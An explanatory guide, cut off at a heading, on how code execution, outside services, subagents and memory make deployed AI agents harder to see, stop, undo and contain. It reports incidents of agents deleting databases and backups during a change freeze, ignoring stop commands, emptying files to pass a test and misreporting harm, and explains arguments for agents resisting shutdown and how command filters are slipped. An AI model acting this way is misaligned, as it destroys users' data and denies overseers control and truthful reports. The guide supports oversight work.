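# How to judge which capabilities make a deployed AI agent harder to control: code execution, outside services, new instances and persistence

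## What control means for a model that only answers and for an agent that acts

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until the task ends. Companies use agents to write and run code, buy goods, sort mailboxes and repair servers. Controlling an agent means being able to direct, stop and correct it. How hard that is depends partly on how capable the model is, and at least as much on what people have connected it to. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 695 documented incidents and concluded that what a person can know, see, stop and undo when something goes wrong depends on how the system is set up as well as on the model.

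The simplest setup is a model connected to nothing. It takes hardly any effort to control, so it is a good baseline for judging how much harder each added capability makes control.

### A model that only answers

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict which text comes next. Developers set the weights during training, and in ordinary use they stay fixed afterwards. When a request arrives, the program picks a likely next word or word fragment, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Then the computation ends, and the weights are unchanged. Such a model is called stateless because each answer depends only on the weights, the text of the request and some deliberate randomness in the choice of words.

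A chatbot seems to remember what its user wrote ten minutes ago because the product sends the earlier conversation to the model with each new message. Without those earlier messages, the model answers as if they had never existed.

A model that only answers can run in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems, where it takes in text and returns text. Suppose an engineer whose server has run out of disk space asks the model for help, and it returns a command that would delete old log files. The server doesn't change until the engineer reads the command, decides that it looks right and runs it.

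### Four questions about control

Writers on the subject cut the idea of control in different ways. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even long discussions of losing control rarely establish what control is. Their own answer is broad: the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more operational and speaks of the practical ability to detect, locate and interrupt a dangerous process. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) adds containment, with each agent in its own sandbox. For someone supervising a single deployed system, most of this comes down to four questions:

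- **See:** can people see what the system did?
- **Stop:** can they stop it?
- **Undo:** can they reverse what it did?
- **Boundary:** can they keep its effects inside a known boundary?

An operator who can detect a problem, stop an agent or undo its actions cannot necessarily do the other two. An off switch interrupts a component that somebody already knows about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that this leaves open whether anyone has detected the danger and whether other instances (running copies of the same model) are still active. Stopping an agent while it is deleting files also does not restore the files it has already deleted.

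For the stateless model in a sandbox, the answer to all four questions is close to yes. Only the model's answers leave the sandbox, so a log of requests and answers is a complete record of what it did. The computation behind an answer remains opaque, but a supervisor doesn't need to understand it to know what came out. People can stop the model by no longer sending requests, since it has no unfinished task to resume. There is nothing to undo, because the model can write a deletion command but can't run it. The boundary is the edge of the sandbox, and only one reader is on the other side.

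These answers take almost no work to get because they follow from the arrangement. Supervisors don't have to trust the model, test it or even know what it can do, and the four answers are the same for a brilliant, badly behaved model as for a dull, harmless one. This assumes that the sandbox really is closed. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that strict containment poses unsolved technical problems and may not be fully achievable for an individual agent, though a model whose only channel is text to a reader must be about the easiest case to contain.

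### Where the baseline gives out

The reader is the weak point in controlling a model that only answers, because a person can do on the model's behalf anything it cannot do for itself, and people act on text for bad reasons as well as good ones.

Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents by autonomy and coded 453 of the 695 as low, meaning that a user took part at each step. Some of these did harm through words alone. A chatbot playing a persona told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address at which to meet; he died while trying to travel there. A report by the consultancy Deloitte, priced at A$440,000, contained fabricated research and quotations that nobody caught until after publication. The group also includes voice assistants that sent recordings or played music, so it is not a clean sample of stateless models. The counts don't measure how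 common such failures are, because they cover only incidents that reached public databases. The incidents do show that serious harm can occur even when a person takes part at every step.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions while labelling data. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Psychologists call this over-reliance automation bias. In another study the report cites, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards the ones it suggested.

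The same difficulty is more serious with code. If the model writes a deletion command that covers one folder too many and the engineer runs it on their own server, the command has the engineer's access and the sandbox offers no protection. A careful engineer would catch the error before running the command, but a tired one might not.

When a model only answers, the person reading the answer has time to consider it and can refuse to act on it. That person may still judge badly, and if they do act, whether the result can be undone depends on what they did.

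### Building an agent out of the same model

A model that only answers becomes an agent when people add four things around it, without changing its weights or how it computes the next word.

The first addition is a loop, in which software feeds the model's output back into its input and runs the model again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the cycle into three steps: gather context, take action, observe the outcome. With only a loop, the model still produces only text, but it may produce a great deal before anyone checks it.

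Tools change much more. The developer gives the model a text description of operations it can request, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending a message. When the model writes a request in the agreed format, a program carries it out and returns the result as more text. *The Law of Stop* (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by their direct access to code, file systems, browsers and outside services, which lets them take actions that a chatbot would only describe. In the disk-space example, the model writes the same deletion command as before, but this time a program runs it, and the engineer may learn about it afterwards.

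The harness is the software that feeds the model its text, carries out its actions and sets its limits. Much of a supervisor's practical power comes from the harness, because it can also keep a log, cap the number of steps, refuse certain commands or hold an action until a person approves it. Two agents built on the same model but with different harnesses can therefore be very different to supervise.

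Finally, an agent can have stored state. The model remains stateless, but the harness can save notes, files and task lists and add them to later inputs. The agent's memory is outside the model and remains after the model stops running, so ending the process no longer ends everything the process started.

The people who deploy an agent also choose how often a person gets a say. *The Law of Stop* describes a scale of systems. At one end, tools only propose actions for a person to approve. In the middle, systems handle well-defined subtasks and hand control back when they meet something unexpected. At the other end, systems run continuously, subject only to a human override. Wang and colleagues focus on the interval between points of human involvement, and they stress that people set it at deployment. All 12 types of failure in their taxonomy occurred at both low and high autonomy, but the form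 each one took, how far it reached and whether anyone could reverse it changed with the level of autonomy.

Their high-autonomy incidents show each of the four answers going bad:

- **See:** a user asked Claude Cowork, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, to tidy a desktop, and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had gone.
- **Stop:** an agent built on the open-source OpenClaw software began deleting a Gmail inbox in bulk, and repeated commands to stop did not halt it.
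- **Undo:** a coding agent in the Cursor editor deleted a company's live database together with its backups, in roughly nine seconds.
- **Boundary:** Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. The people it cut off had never dealt with the agent at all.

A deployment plan that promises human oversight should be judged with the nine-second figure in mind. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that traditional tools such as emergency switches and rollbacks may fail when systems act faster than people can follow or take steps nobody can reverse. It adds that deployers have an incentive to limit oversight, because effective oversight costs money and reduces the independence that made the agent worth buying.

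### Capability, affordance, permission and propensity

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish four things that discussions of what an agent "can do" often mix up. A capability is something a system can do under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and enough resources. An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the environment that lets the system affect the world. A permission is authorisation to use an affordance. A propensity is what the system tends to do in real conditions.

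A model that can write a deletion command has that capability whether or not it is connected to anything. Without a terminal (a window through which a computer accepts typed commands), it has no affordance for deleting files. Its propensities then hardly matter, because even if it wrote the command in every answer, no file would be deleted unless a person ran it.

A model with a terminal has the affordance to delete files. If the terminal runs under an account that can read files but not delete them, the model lacks the permission, and a delete command returns an error. If the account can also delete files, whether the model deletes data depends only on its propensity, meaning how often it deletes something nobody asked it to delete. Suppose, for illustration, that this happens in one run in a thousand, where a run is one complete attempt at a task. An operator who starts 10,000 runs a month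 should then expect about ten unwanted deletions a month. With the read-only account, the same operator should expect none, even though the model's propensity is unchanged.

"Permission" can mean what an agent has been told it may do or what the system lets it do. In 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes. The founder had told the agent not to make changes, but the system still carried out the deletion. A rule in the instructions works only to the extent that the model tends to follow instructions, while a rule that the account or the harness enforces holds even if the model ignores it, as long as the agent can't get around it.

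The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also lists these matters separately. The chapter is part of the voluntary code of practice that developers can use to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It classes skill at using tools as a model capability, access to tools and the level of human oversight as affordances, and a model's tendency to resist changes to its goals as a propensity.

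Separating affordances, permissions, capabilities and propensities is useful because some are easier to determine than others. A deployer can list an agent's affordances and permissions, since somebody granted them. Capabilities require testing, and propensities can only be estimated, even after a lot of testing. Stix and colleagues find no consensus on which capabilities and propensities would lead to loss of control, or at what level, so they base their method on deployment context, affordances and permissions instead.

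### What counts as loss of control

People use "loss of control" to describe very different events. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term poorly defined. *Signals in the Noise* illustrates the range: the term technically covers both a chatbot that slips past a guardrail and a superintelligent system that resists shutdown while gathering resources across the world. The Replit deletion is a useful test case because it counts as loss of control under some of the main definitions but not others.

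| Source | What loss of control means | Does the Replit deletion count? |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No |
| European Commission | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Stix and colleagues | An event causes great damage and is hard or impossible to contain | No; it is a "deviation" |

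Bengio and colleagues explicitly distinguish their severe scenarios from the unreliable behaviour of present systems. Their 2026 wording also makes clear that a case counts as loss of control even if recovery is possible but very expensive. The 2025 edition of the report left this unclear with the phrase "no clear path to regaining control".

The European Commission's description of loss of control sets no minimum level of harm. It could therefore cover a founder who forbids changes and still loses a database, because the founder failed to direct the system reliably. Stix and colleagues argue against that reading. The code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. One company's lost database does not meet those conditions.

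Their own proposal replaces the yes-or-no question with three degrees:

- **Deviation** covers events that do some harm or cause inconvenience but are easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main example.

Only the bounded and strict degrees count as loss of control for them.

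The scheme is based on a review of 130 works, which yielded 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Twelve of these were concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. Eight were classed as bounded and four as strict. None were classed as deviation, the category for damage below about $1.4 billion. That threshold comes from US planning for national emergencies and is adjusted for inflation.

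The scheme is more useful for describing scale than for judging control. Stix and colleagues meant to place events on two axes, how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt, but they used the same dollar estimate for both. The plot therefore cannot show an agent that defeats every attempt to shut it down but happens to do little damage. Such an event would still be alarming news about control, and Stix and colleagues themselves allow that some deviations may be early warnings of worse. For somebody deciding on a deployment, the European wording is the better working definition. It says that people have lost control when they can no longer reliably direct, stop or correct the system, and a supervisor can check those abilities. Apollo's degrees can then describe how bad the result is.

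### Losing control without a fight

In the scenarios that get the most attention, an AI system works against its supervisors by hiding what it does, evading monitoring or resisting shutdown. Bengio and colleagues call this active loss of control. Passive loss of control happens without such resistance. People hand over more and more decisions because the system performs well or because competitors are doing the same, until they rely on it too heavily to check it or do without it.

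*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes a similar distinction between adversarial and accidental loss of control. Accidental cases call for something like a circuit breaker, which cuts the process off, while adversarial cases call for a response that can escalate. Its accidental category is the wider of the two because it also includes groups of agents that interact too fast for anyone to intervene.

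Passive loss of control can also happen on a small scale. A reviewer may check an agent's first fifty actions carefully, then only glance at the next five hundred before approving them. The log is complete and the stop button works, so the four answers have not changed on paper, but nobody is reading the log. Skills can fade as well, and an organisation that has forgotten how to do a job by hand will hesitate to switch off the agent that does it. In one clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by about 6% three months after they began working with AI support.

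### Why a system might resist at all

Software might oppose being switched off even without a survival instinct or malice. The usual argument, known as instrumental convergence, starts with a system that selects actions by how well they serve some goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown, so the system will tend to favor actions that gain resources or prevent interference. For example, an agent whose only task is to free disk space cannot free any more after someone stops it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, state the thesis for a "sufficiently goal-directed" agent, and the argument depends heavily on that qualifier.

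A system trained on human text may not pursue goals as single-mindedly as the argument assumes. Its developers may also have trained it to accept correction, in which case resisting would work against its own goals. Even when a step would help a system reach its goal, the system may not take it. The argument gives a reason to expect such behaviour, but only testing can show whether a given agent is prone to it. Uuk and colleagues rate loss of control as "weakly plausible" on the evidence so far, a grade for the quality of the studies rather than a probability. Some of the experts Bengio and colleagues cite consider even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time.

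A deployer does not have to settle that dispute first. Uuk and colleagues note that a system which faithfully pursues its developers' aims will stay controllable, but that sufficient safety measures might also keep a system that does not under control. To resist control, a system needs the means as well as a motive. The stateless model in its sandbox has no means to resist, because its computation ends once the answer is complete. Holding passwords, starting further instances and leaving scheduled jobs behind all give an agent such means.

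## Listing what a deployed agent can do and reach

The first step in judging an agent is to list what it is for, what people have connected it to and what it can affect through those connections. Most permissions also give indirect access to other systems, which seldom appear on an approval form.

Two published procedures help with listing what an agent can do and reach. Apollo Research's procedure starts from a single deployment, while the Singapore government's suits an organisation that has many agents to approve.

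### Apollo's procedure

Stix and colleagues ask the assessor to record the deployment context, the affordances and the permissions. The deployment context combines a use case with an environment. For example, an army might use one AI system to transcribe archive documents and another to help select targets. The two systems share an environment, but only targeting is high-stakes as Stix and colleagues use the term, because a malfunction there would do severe harm and people would have little time to stop one failure from setting off others.

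For each affordance and permission, the assessor records whether the task needs it and what unwanted behaviour it would make possible. The assessor also checks whether granting it would turn an ordinary deployment into a high-stakes one, as connecting a low-risk scheduling assistant to a hospital's patient records would.

Stix and colleagues use the example of an agent that manages a person's email. The proposed agent has access to the mail system, the internet and the user's files, and can read the calendar. It may read, send and delete messages and download attachments. They find that the task requires neither internet access nor deletion. The user can supply any information the agent needs to answer mail, and the agent can clear an inbox by archiving messages, which the user can reverse. The remaining permissions still create a serious problem, because an agent that can open the user's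 files and send mail can attach any file on the computer to a message to anyone.

A careful reader of the example notices that combination, but the checklist covers affordances and permissions one at a time. Stix and colleagues leave the question of which combinations compound each other to future research. They also leave attacks out of the example, although an outsider could email instructions to the agent. They recommend threat modelling for failures that spread between connected systems, but don't explain how to trace the connections. The procedure starts from a list of proposed affordances, so a deployer who has forgotten about a saved password can answer every question without coming across it.

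### Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability framework

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. An assessor using ARC describes an agent's components (model, instructions, tools and memory), its design (how agents connect, what access each one has and how people monitor them) and its capabilities. ARC lists 13 capabilities, including planning, delegating to other agents, executing code, making business transactions and managing computer systems. In ARC, a "capability" is an action the system can carry out with its tools, which is closer to what Apollo calls an affordance than to a skill.

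Khoo and colleagues prefer listing capabilities to listing tools because tools and actions don't correspond one to one. Several competing search tools do the same thing, while a single connector to the code-hosting site GitHub lets an agent read proposed changes and commit code. A list of product names would also go out of date quickly.

Each capability brings its own risks, in addition to what GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* calls baseline risks, which apply to every agent. The assessor scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and keeps those that reach the organisation's threshold on both. Khoo and colleagues demonstrate this on two invented systems. Researcher, which searches the web and writes reports, has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 are kept. Vibe Coder, which builds and deploys web applications for people who can't program, has 48, of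 which 25 are kept. These totals are only illustrative, since the paper's risk register contains 46 risks, fewer than the 48 counted for Vibe Coder.

Requiring a risk to meet thresholds for both impact and likelihood is a weakness when the concern is loss of control, because the worst losses of control are likely to be severe but uncommon. Researcher's thresholds are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so a risk with the maximum impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would be left off the list.

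ARC also lists the kinds of action an agent can take, but not what those actions can affect. "File and data management" covers both an agent that edits one spreadsheet and an agent that edits the payroll database, and the assessment reflects the difference only if the assessor thinks of it when scoring impact. Khoo and colleagues say that risks from interacting capabilities may remain after all controls are in place, and they acknowledge that the framework has not been empirically evaluated. Even so, Singapore's national guidance on agents refers readers to ARC for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*.

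The two procedures work well together because an assessor can use ARC's 13 capabilities to notice what is missing from a list and Apollo's questions to decide whether each item belongs there. Neither includes a method for finding out which systems accept a given credential.

### What someone granted and what the agent can reach

Granted access consists of the tools, accounts and credentials that somebody deliberately gave the agent. Reachable access is everything the agent could affect by using them, including whatever they open in turn. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can get into a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if it has the user's login, or by running code if it has an access token. If an operator refuses the Drive tool but the agent's browser is already logged in to Google, an inventory entry of "no access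 to Drive" correctly describes the granted access but not the reachable access.

Credentials often let an agent do more than its tool descriptions mention. Suppose a tool posts test results to a company's chat channel, and its token also gives access to private channels because the person who created it accepted the default settings. The tool's description mentions only posting. But the chat service checks only the token, so an agent that can read the token in the tool's configuration file can do anything the token allows.

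If one agent can write a file and another can read it, the two can exchange messages, whatever the folder is for. At OpenAI, agents used a store for software packages as a message board. An inventory is therefore wrong if it lists a shared folder under "storage" but rules out communication between the agents.

### Working through one agent

Consider an invented company that runs a billing service and sets up an agent to fix bugs in it. The approval form lists five permissions:

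- a terminal on the server where the company builds its software;
- the company's package store, where programmers publish pieces of code for one another to reuse;
- a cloud key for restarting a test server;
- the right to start subagents;
- a memory file with notes for the next session.

An inventory of this agent could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the task, where the agent runs and who answers for it.
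2. List every grant from the live configuration, because the design document only shows what somebody intended.
3. Find out what each grant opens. For a credential, look up its scope in the system that issued it. For a store, find out who else reads from it and writes to it.
4. Repeat the question once for everything found in step 3.
5. Beside each entry, note who owns the affected system, whether anyone has checked the entry or merely assumed it, and how people would see, stop and undo an action there.

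Stopping after two steps outward is a compromise. A single step tends to miss other people's machines, while three steps may include most of what a well-connected company owns, making the list too broad to help with decisions.

| Permission on the form | One step outward | Two steps outward |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal, under a programmer's account | Every file the account can open, including saved passwords; every machine the build server can contact | Other projects and services that accept those passwords; messages and code changes in the programmer's name |
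| Package store | Outside code that the agent installs; packages that colleagues' programs use | Anything the outside code does with the terminal's rights; colleagues' laptops and the live billing servers, at their next update |
| Cloud key | Other machines in the same cloud account, including the live billing servers; stored backups | New machines that keep running and costing money after the task; customer records inside the backups |
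| Subagents | More instances with the same grants | Many changes before a reviewer has seen the first; instructions between instances that no person reads |
| Memory file | Every later session of the agent | Actions next month based on a mistaken note from today |

The five permissions lead to 17 further entries. These include customer records and a colleague's laptop, which the agent can reach without hacking anything, even though nobody gave it access to them directly. The terminal gives such wide access because the company set it up under an existing programmer's account, which was quicker than creating a new one. The cloud key does too, because it covers the whole cloud account, although the form describes only the key's purpose.

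The package store shows why the second step matters. The agent publishes a corrected package, as it should, and the live billing servers install it from the store overnight, as designed. If the correction contains a mistake, the mistake reaches customers through servers the agent has no login for.

Subagents add hardly any new destinations, but they multiply the activity at each one. The memory file extends effects into later sessions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) includes several of these routes among the recognised risks of agents: a compromised agent that plants instructions in messages to others, corrupted memory, and malicious tools or plugins from the software supply chain.

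Once the table is complete, it helps to regroup it by destination, listing every route to each important one. The live billing servers appear twice, under the package store and under the cloud key. Withdrawing the key alone would not make those servers safe, because the agent could still reach them through the package store.

The table shows what the agent's connections make possible, whether or not the agent is able or inclined to use them. Some entries will be wrong, for instance because a firewall blocks a connection that looked open, so the assessor should record which entries someone has checked.

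### What deployed agents have in practice

Public data on deployed agents covers their tools, their documented safeguards and the way people supervise them, though each source leaves large gaps.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to other software, and an MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from public servers created between November 2024 and February 2026 and used a language model to classify them. Over those 16 months, the share of downloads going to tools that change something, such as editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65%. The rest went to tools that only read or analyse data.

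General-purpose tools, such as browsers and programs that run arbitrary code, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. These tools have the widest gap between the access an agent is granted and what it can reach, because what it can reach through a browser depends on which sites the browser is logged in to. The classification behind these percentages is rather rough, since human experts agreed with the model's label only 72% of the time. Downloads count installations, so they are a better measure of what developers try out than of what companies run every day.

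Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked at finished products. They selected 30 prominent general-purpose agents available by the end of 2025 and recorded 45 pieces of information about each, using public documents and correspondence with the developers. They did not test the agents. Twenty of the 30 support MCP, so their users can attach further tools. Several results bear directly on control:

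| Feature | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Runs autonomously with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
| Documented sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Detailed record of actions visible to the user | 10 |
| No monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |

A feature that is "not documented" may still exist, and a deployer may find a stop button that the public manual omits. Eight of the 45 items concern safety and evaluation, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents, and Staufer and colleagues found nothing public for 135 of them. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests. Only four had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

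The products that businesses use to build their own agents had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty. Responsibility for these agents is also the hardest to assign, because the company that sells the platform cannot foresee every use and the business that configures the agent cannot inspect the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product that neither party fully controls. The deployer has to compile most of the inventory for such an agent, because no one else knows which databases and accounts it connects to.

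Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, meaning single requests by a model to use a tool, from the interface that other companies' software uses to access Anthropic's models. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve actions. About 73% appeared to involve a person, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

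These figures are less reassuring than they look. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. Even at 0.8%, irreversible actions number about 8,000 in the sample. The researchers also could not link individual calls into longer sequences, so a file read followed by an email, each harmless-looking by itself, would count as two low-risk actions.

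An inventory that records "a person approves every action" may describe only the agent's default setting. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires a person to approve each action by default. Anthropic could follow whole sessions, and it found that users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many of them had moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in.

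### How an inventory goes wrong

An agent may keep permissions it no longer needs. The billing company might give its agent access to an old database for a weekend data transfer, and the agent may still have that access a year later because nobody was assigned to remove it. A permission can also become riskier while its entry in the inventory stays the same. Stix and colleagues recommend a new assessment at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, for example when a more capable model replaces the old one or when an inbox starts to receive more confidential mail.

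Rights inherited from a user are harder to spot. An agent that runs under a person's account has all of that person's permissions, including any left over from earlier jobs and forgotten projects. The approval form may list only "access to the billing code" when the account can reach much more of the company's systems. The logs are also less useful, because they record the agent's actions under the person's name. ARC's register lists overly broad roles as a risk, and one of its controls is to give each agent a separate identity with no shared credentials.

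An agent can also gain tools after the review, for example when a reviewer approves an MCP server with four tools and its next version offers six. New servers are now quick to produce. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of those published in January 2025 and 62% of those published in February 2026, and these figures exclude any assistance that left no label. Stein also suggests that agents may write their own tools as a task requires, and no public collection would contain these. A list of tools can never be complete for an agent with a terminal, so the assessor should concentrate on the agent's accounts and credentials and the machines it can contact.

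Users often give an agent new access. Requests for missing credentials, tokens or access made up 12% of the cases in which Claude Code stopped on its own. Anthropic does not report how often users agreed. A user who agrees mainly wants the job finished, and gives the agent access that no reviewer has seen.

Someone has to be told about all these changes. GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* describes a registry that GovTech is building as the government prepares to provide agents to around 150,000 public officers. The registry will track who owns each agent and what it does.

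## Assessing code execution

An agent with a terminal can make its own tools, yet an approval form lists terminal access on one line, just like "read the calendar". An assessor who gives the two lines equal weight will badly underestimate how much harder the terminal makes the agent to control.

### Fixed tools and general code

The operator of the server that has run out of disk space could give an agent three fixed tools: one to list log files, one to compress a log file and one to delete a log file more than thirty days old. A reviewer can read each tool's code, work out the worst use of the tool and test it. The harness can also check every request, because each one specifies the tool and any file to act on. The agent can't touch the payroll database, whatever order it uses the tools in, because none of them can access it.

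A terminal gives an agent a single tool, which runs whatever text the agent writes as a program. The agent can use it to delete old logs, but also to search other folders, download and run a program, or contact another machine. A reviewer cannot list every possible action in advance, because the agent composes them as it works.

Menus have weaknesses too. Tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous together, as they were for the email agent that could open any file and send mail. A single tool can also accept what amounts to code, as one that takes any database query does. An assessor should treat such a tool as code execution, whatever its name.

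Operators give agents terminals because terminals are useful. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same office tasks with different sets of tools. On 174 tasks in a simulated software company, agents with 60 fixed tools fully completed about 25%, while agents with only a terminal completed about half. The gap was smaller for analysis in banking, consulting and law, at roughly 24% with the fixed tools and 29% with the terminal. The terminal was also cheaper to run in every comparison. Mak and colleagues wrote the 60 tools themselves, and a better set might narrow the gap.

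They also tried a compromise, in which the agent writes programs that can call only the fixed tools. This scored lower than the terminal on both sets of tasks. They recommend a terminal where the operator can isolate whatever it runs, and the restricted programs where security or compliance rules require a fixed set of tools. Much then depends on how good the isolation is.

### Why no checker can clear every program

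An operator who lets an agent keep its terminal can have a checker read each program before it runs, but no checker can be perfect. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, applies to any question about what programs do when they run, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. It shows that no general procedure can always answer such a question correctly from a program's text. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives an example that matters to deployers, the question of whether an agent uses only approved interfaces.

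Suppose a company sells a checker that always determines correctly whether a program will ever delete the customer database. Its owner could take any program, prevent the program's own code from touching the database, and add an instruction to delete the database when that code finishes. The combined program would delete the database if and only if the original program finishes. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any program ever finishes.

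Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. If a perfect predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite. It would run forever if predicted to finish and finish if predicted to run forever, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applied this reasoning to a gatekeeper that must approve an AI assistant's programs. One such program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and takes a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026. In a simulation, the program checked every even number up to about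 two million without taking the forbidden action, but this doesn't prove that it would never do so at a larger number. Watching a program can prove that it breaks a rule, but for some safe programs, no amount of watching can prove that they never will.

The theorem concerns a checker that must be right about every program, so it is less discouraging in everyday work than it sounds. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one among those whose behaviour the simulation could settle. The hard cases are programs built to delay or disguise what they do. Random programs are a poor stand-in for an agent's code, but the result suggests that imperfect checks are worth having against ordinary mistakes and are much less reliable against an attacker.

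Real programs also run under time limits, so the question can be answered in principle. But Pérez-Acle proved that, for some programs, a checker that is always right must run for about as long as the program itself. In those cases, it would have little advantage over running the program in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden action if the program attempts it.

A gatekeeper can still guarantee that the programs it accepts are safe if it is allowed to reject some harmless ones. It accepts only programs of a simple form that it can prove safe. Limiting an agent to a fixed set of tools involves the same tradeoff, because it also rules out some harmless tasks. Mak and colleagues' agents, for example, could finish some tasks only with a terminal.

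### What a reviewer of commands sees

Reviewers run into trouble long before the theorem applies, because a command often doesn't contain the code it runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one report, the harness showed the user a short, routine-looking command that ran a project's setup script, so approving the command meant approving whatever the script contained.

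Many harnesses use filters, which compare the text of a command with a list of patterns, then allow it, block it or refer it to the user. Four of the six major harnesses that Zhong and colleagues examined come with at least 75 rules. But many different commands can delete a file, and the same command can have different effects depending on the files around it. Filters that missed a command's real effect contributed to 52 of the 290 reports. In 77, the harness's rules for its fixed tools did not apply to the terminal, so an agent could read or delete files that those tools protected.

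Supervision therefore has to shift from reviewing actions to limiting which files, machines and accounts the code can touch, whatever it does. If the operating system blocks the agent's access to a folder, it also blocks every program the agent runs, including programs nobody has read.

### Speed

When an agent has only fixed tools, each request does one known thing, and a supervisor can step in before the next. A terminal request can hold a whole program, so a person who approves one request may be approving hundreds of operations. In Mak and colleagues' simulated company, the median request from terminal-only agents contained four commands, and more than a quarter of requests contained loops or similar instructions.

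If a stop button only prevents the model from making its next request, any program the model has already started will keep running. Many harnesses add a time limit. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the description of a terminal tool that ends a command after 120 seconds by default, and after 600 at most. Such a limit is a sensible way to catch a program that hangs, but it would not have helped the company that lost its database and backups in nine seconds.

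### Side effects nobody asked for

According to the same tool description, the harness does not track which files a command has changed. The log of such an agent records every command it gave but may omit what those commands did, so supervisors need a separate record of the effects.

An agent can produce the correct result and still cause damage that a test of the result misses. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must add one file to the end of another, renumber the lines, and make sure that running the script again doesn't add the same text twice. The agent met the last condition by emptying the file it had copied from, which the user had not asked it to change. The test passed because the merged file was correct.

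Leading agents completed 95% of the benchmark's 150 tasks, but only 37% without causing the specific harm each task tested for. Chen and colleagues built the benchmark with an automated search that reworded ordinary tasks until an agent did the job and caused harm, then kept the 150 best examples, so these figures don't estimate everyday risk. The results do show that checking the finished work is a poor way to detect damage. The agents tested were stronger than every model used to build the benchmark, so the problem carried over to more capable models.

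A supervisor also cannot rely on the agent to report the harm. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time and gave a false account of events 11% of the time. Most users noticed the harm at once, but harm that nobody ever notices seldom leads to a public report, so such cases are probably underrepresented.

### Destructive commands

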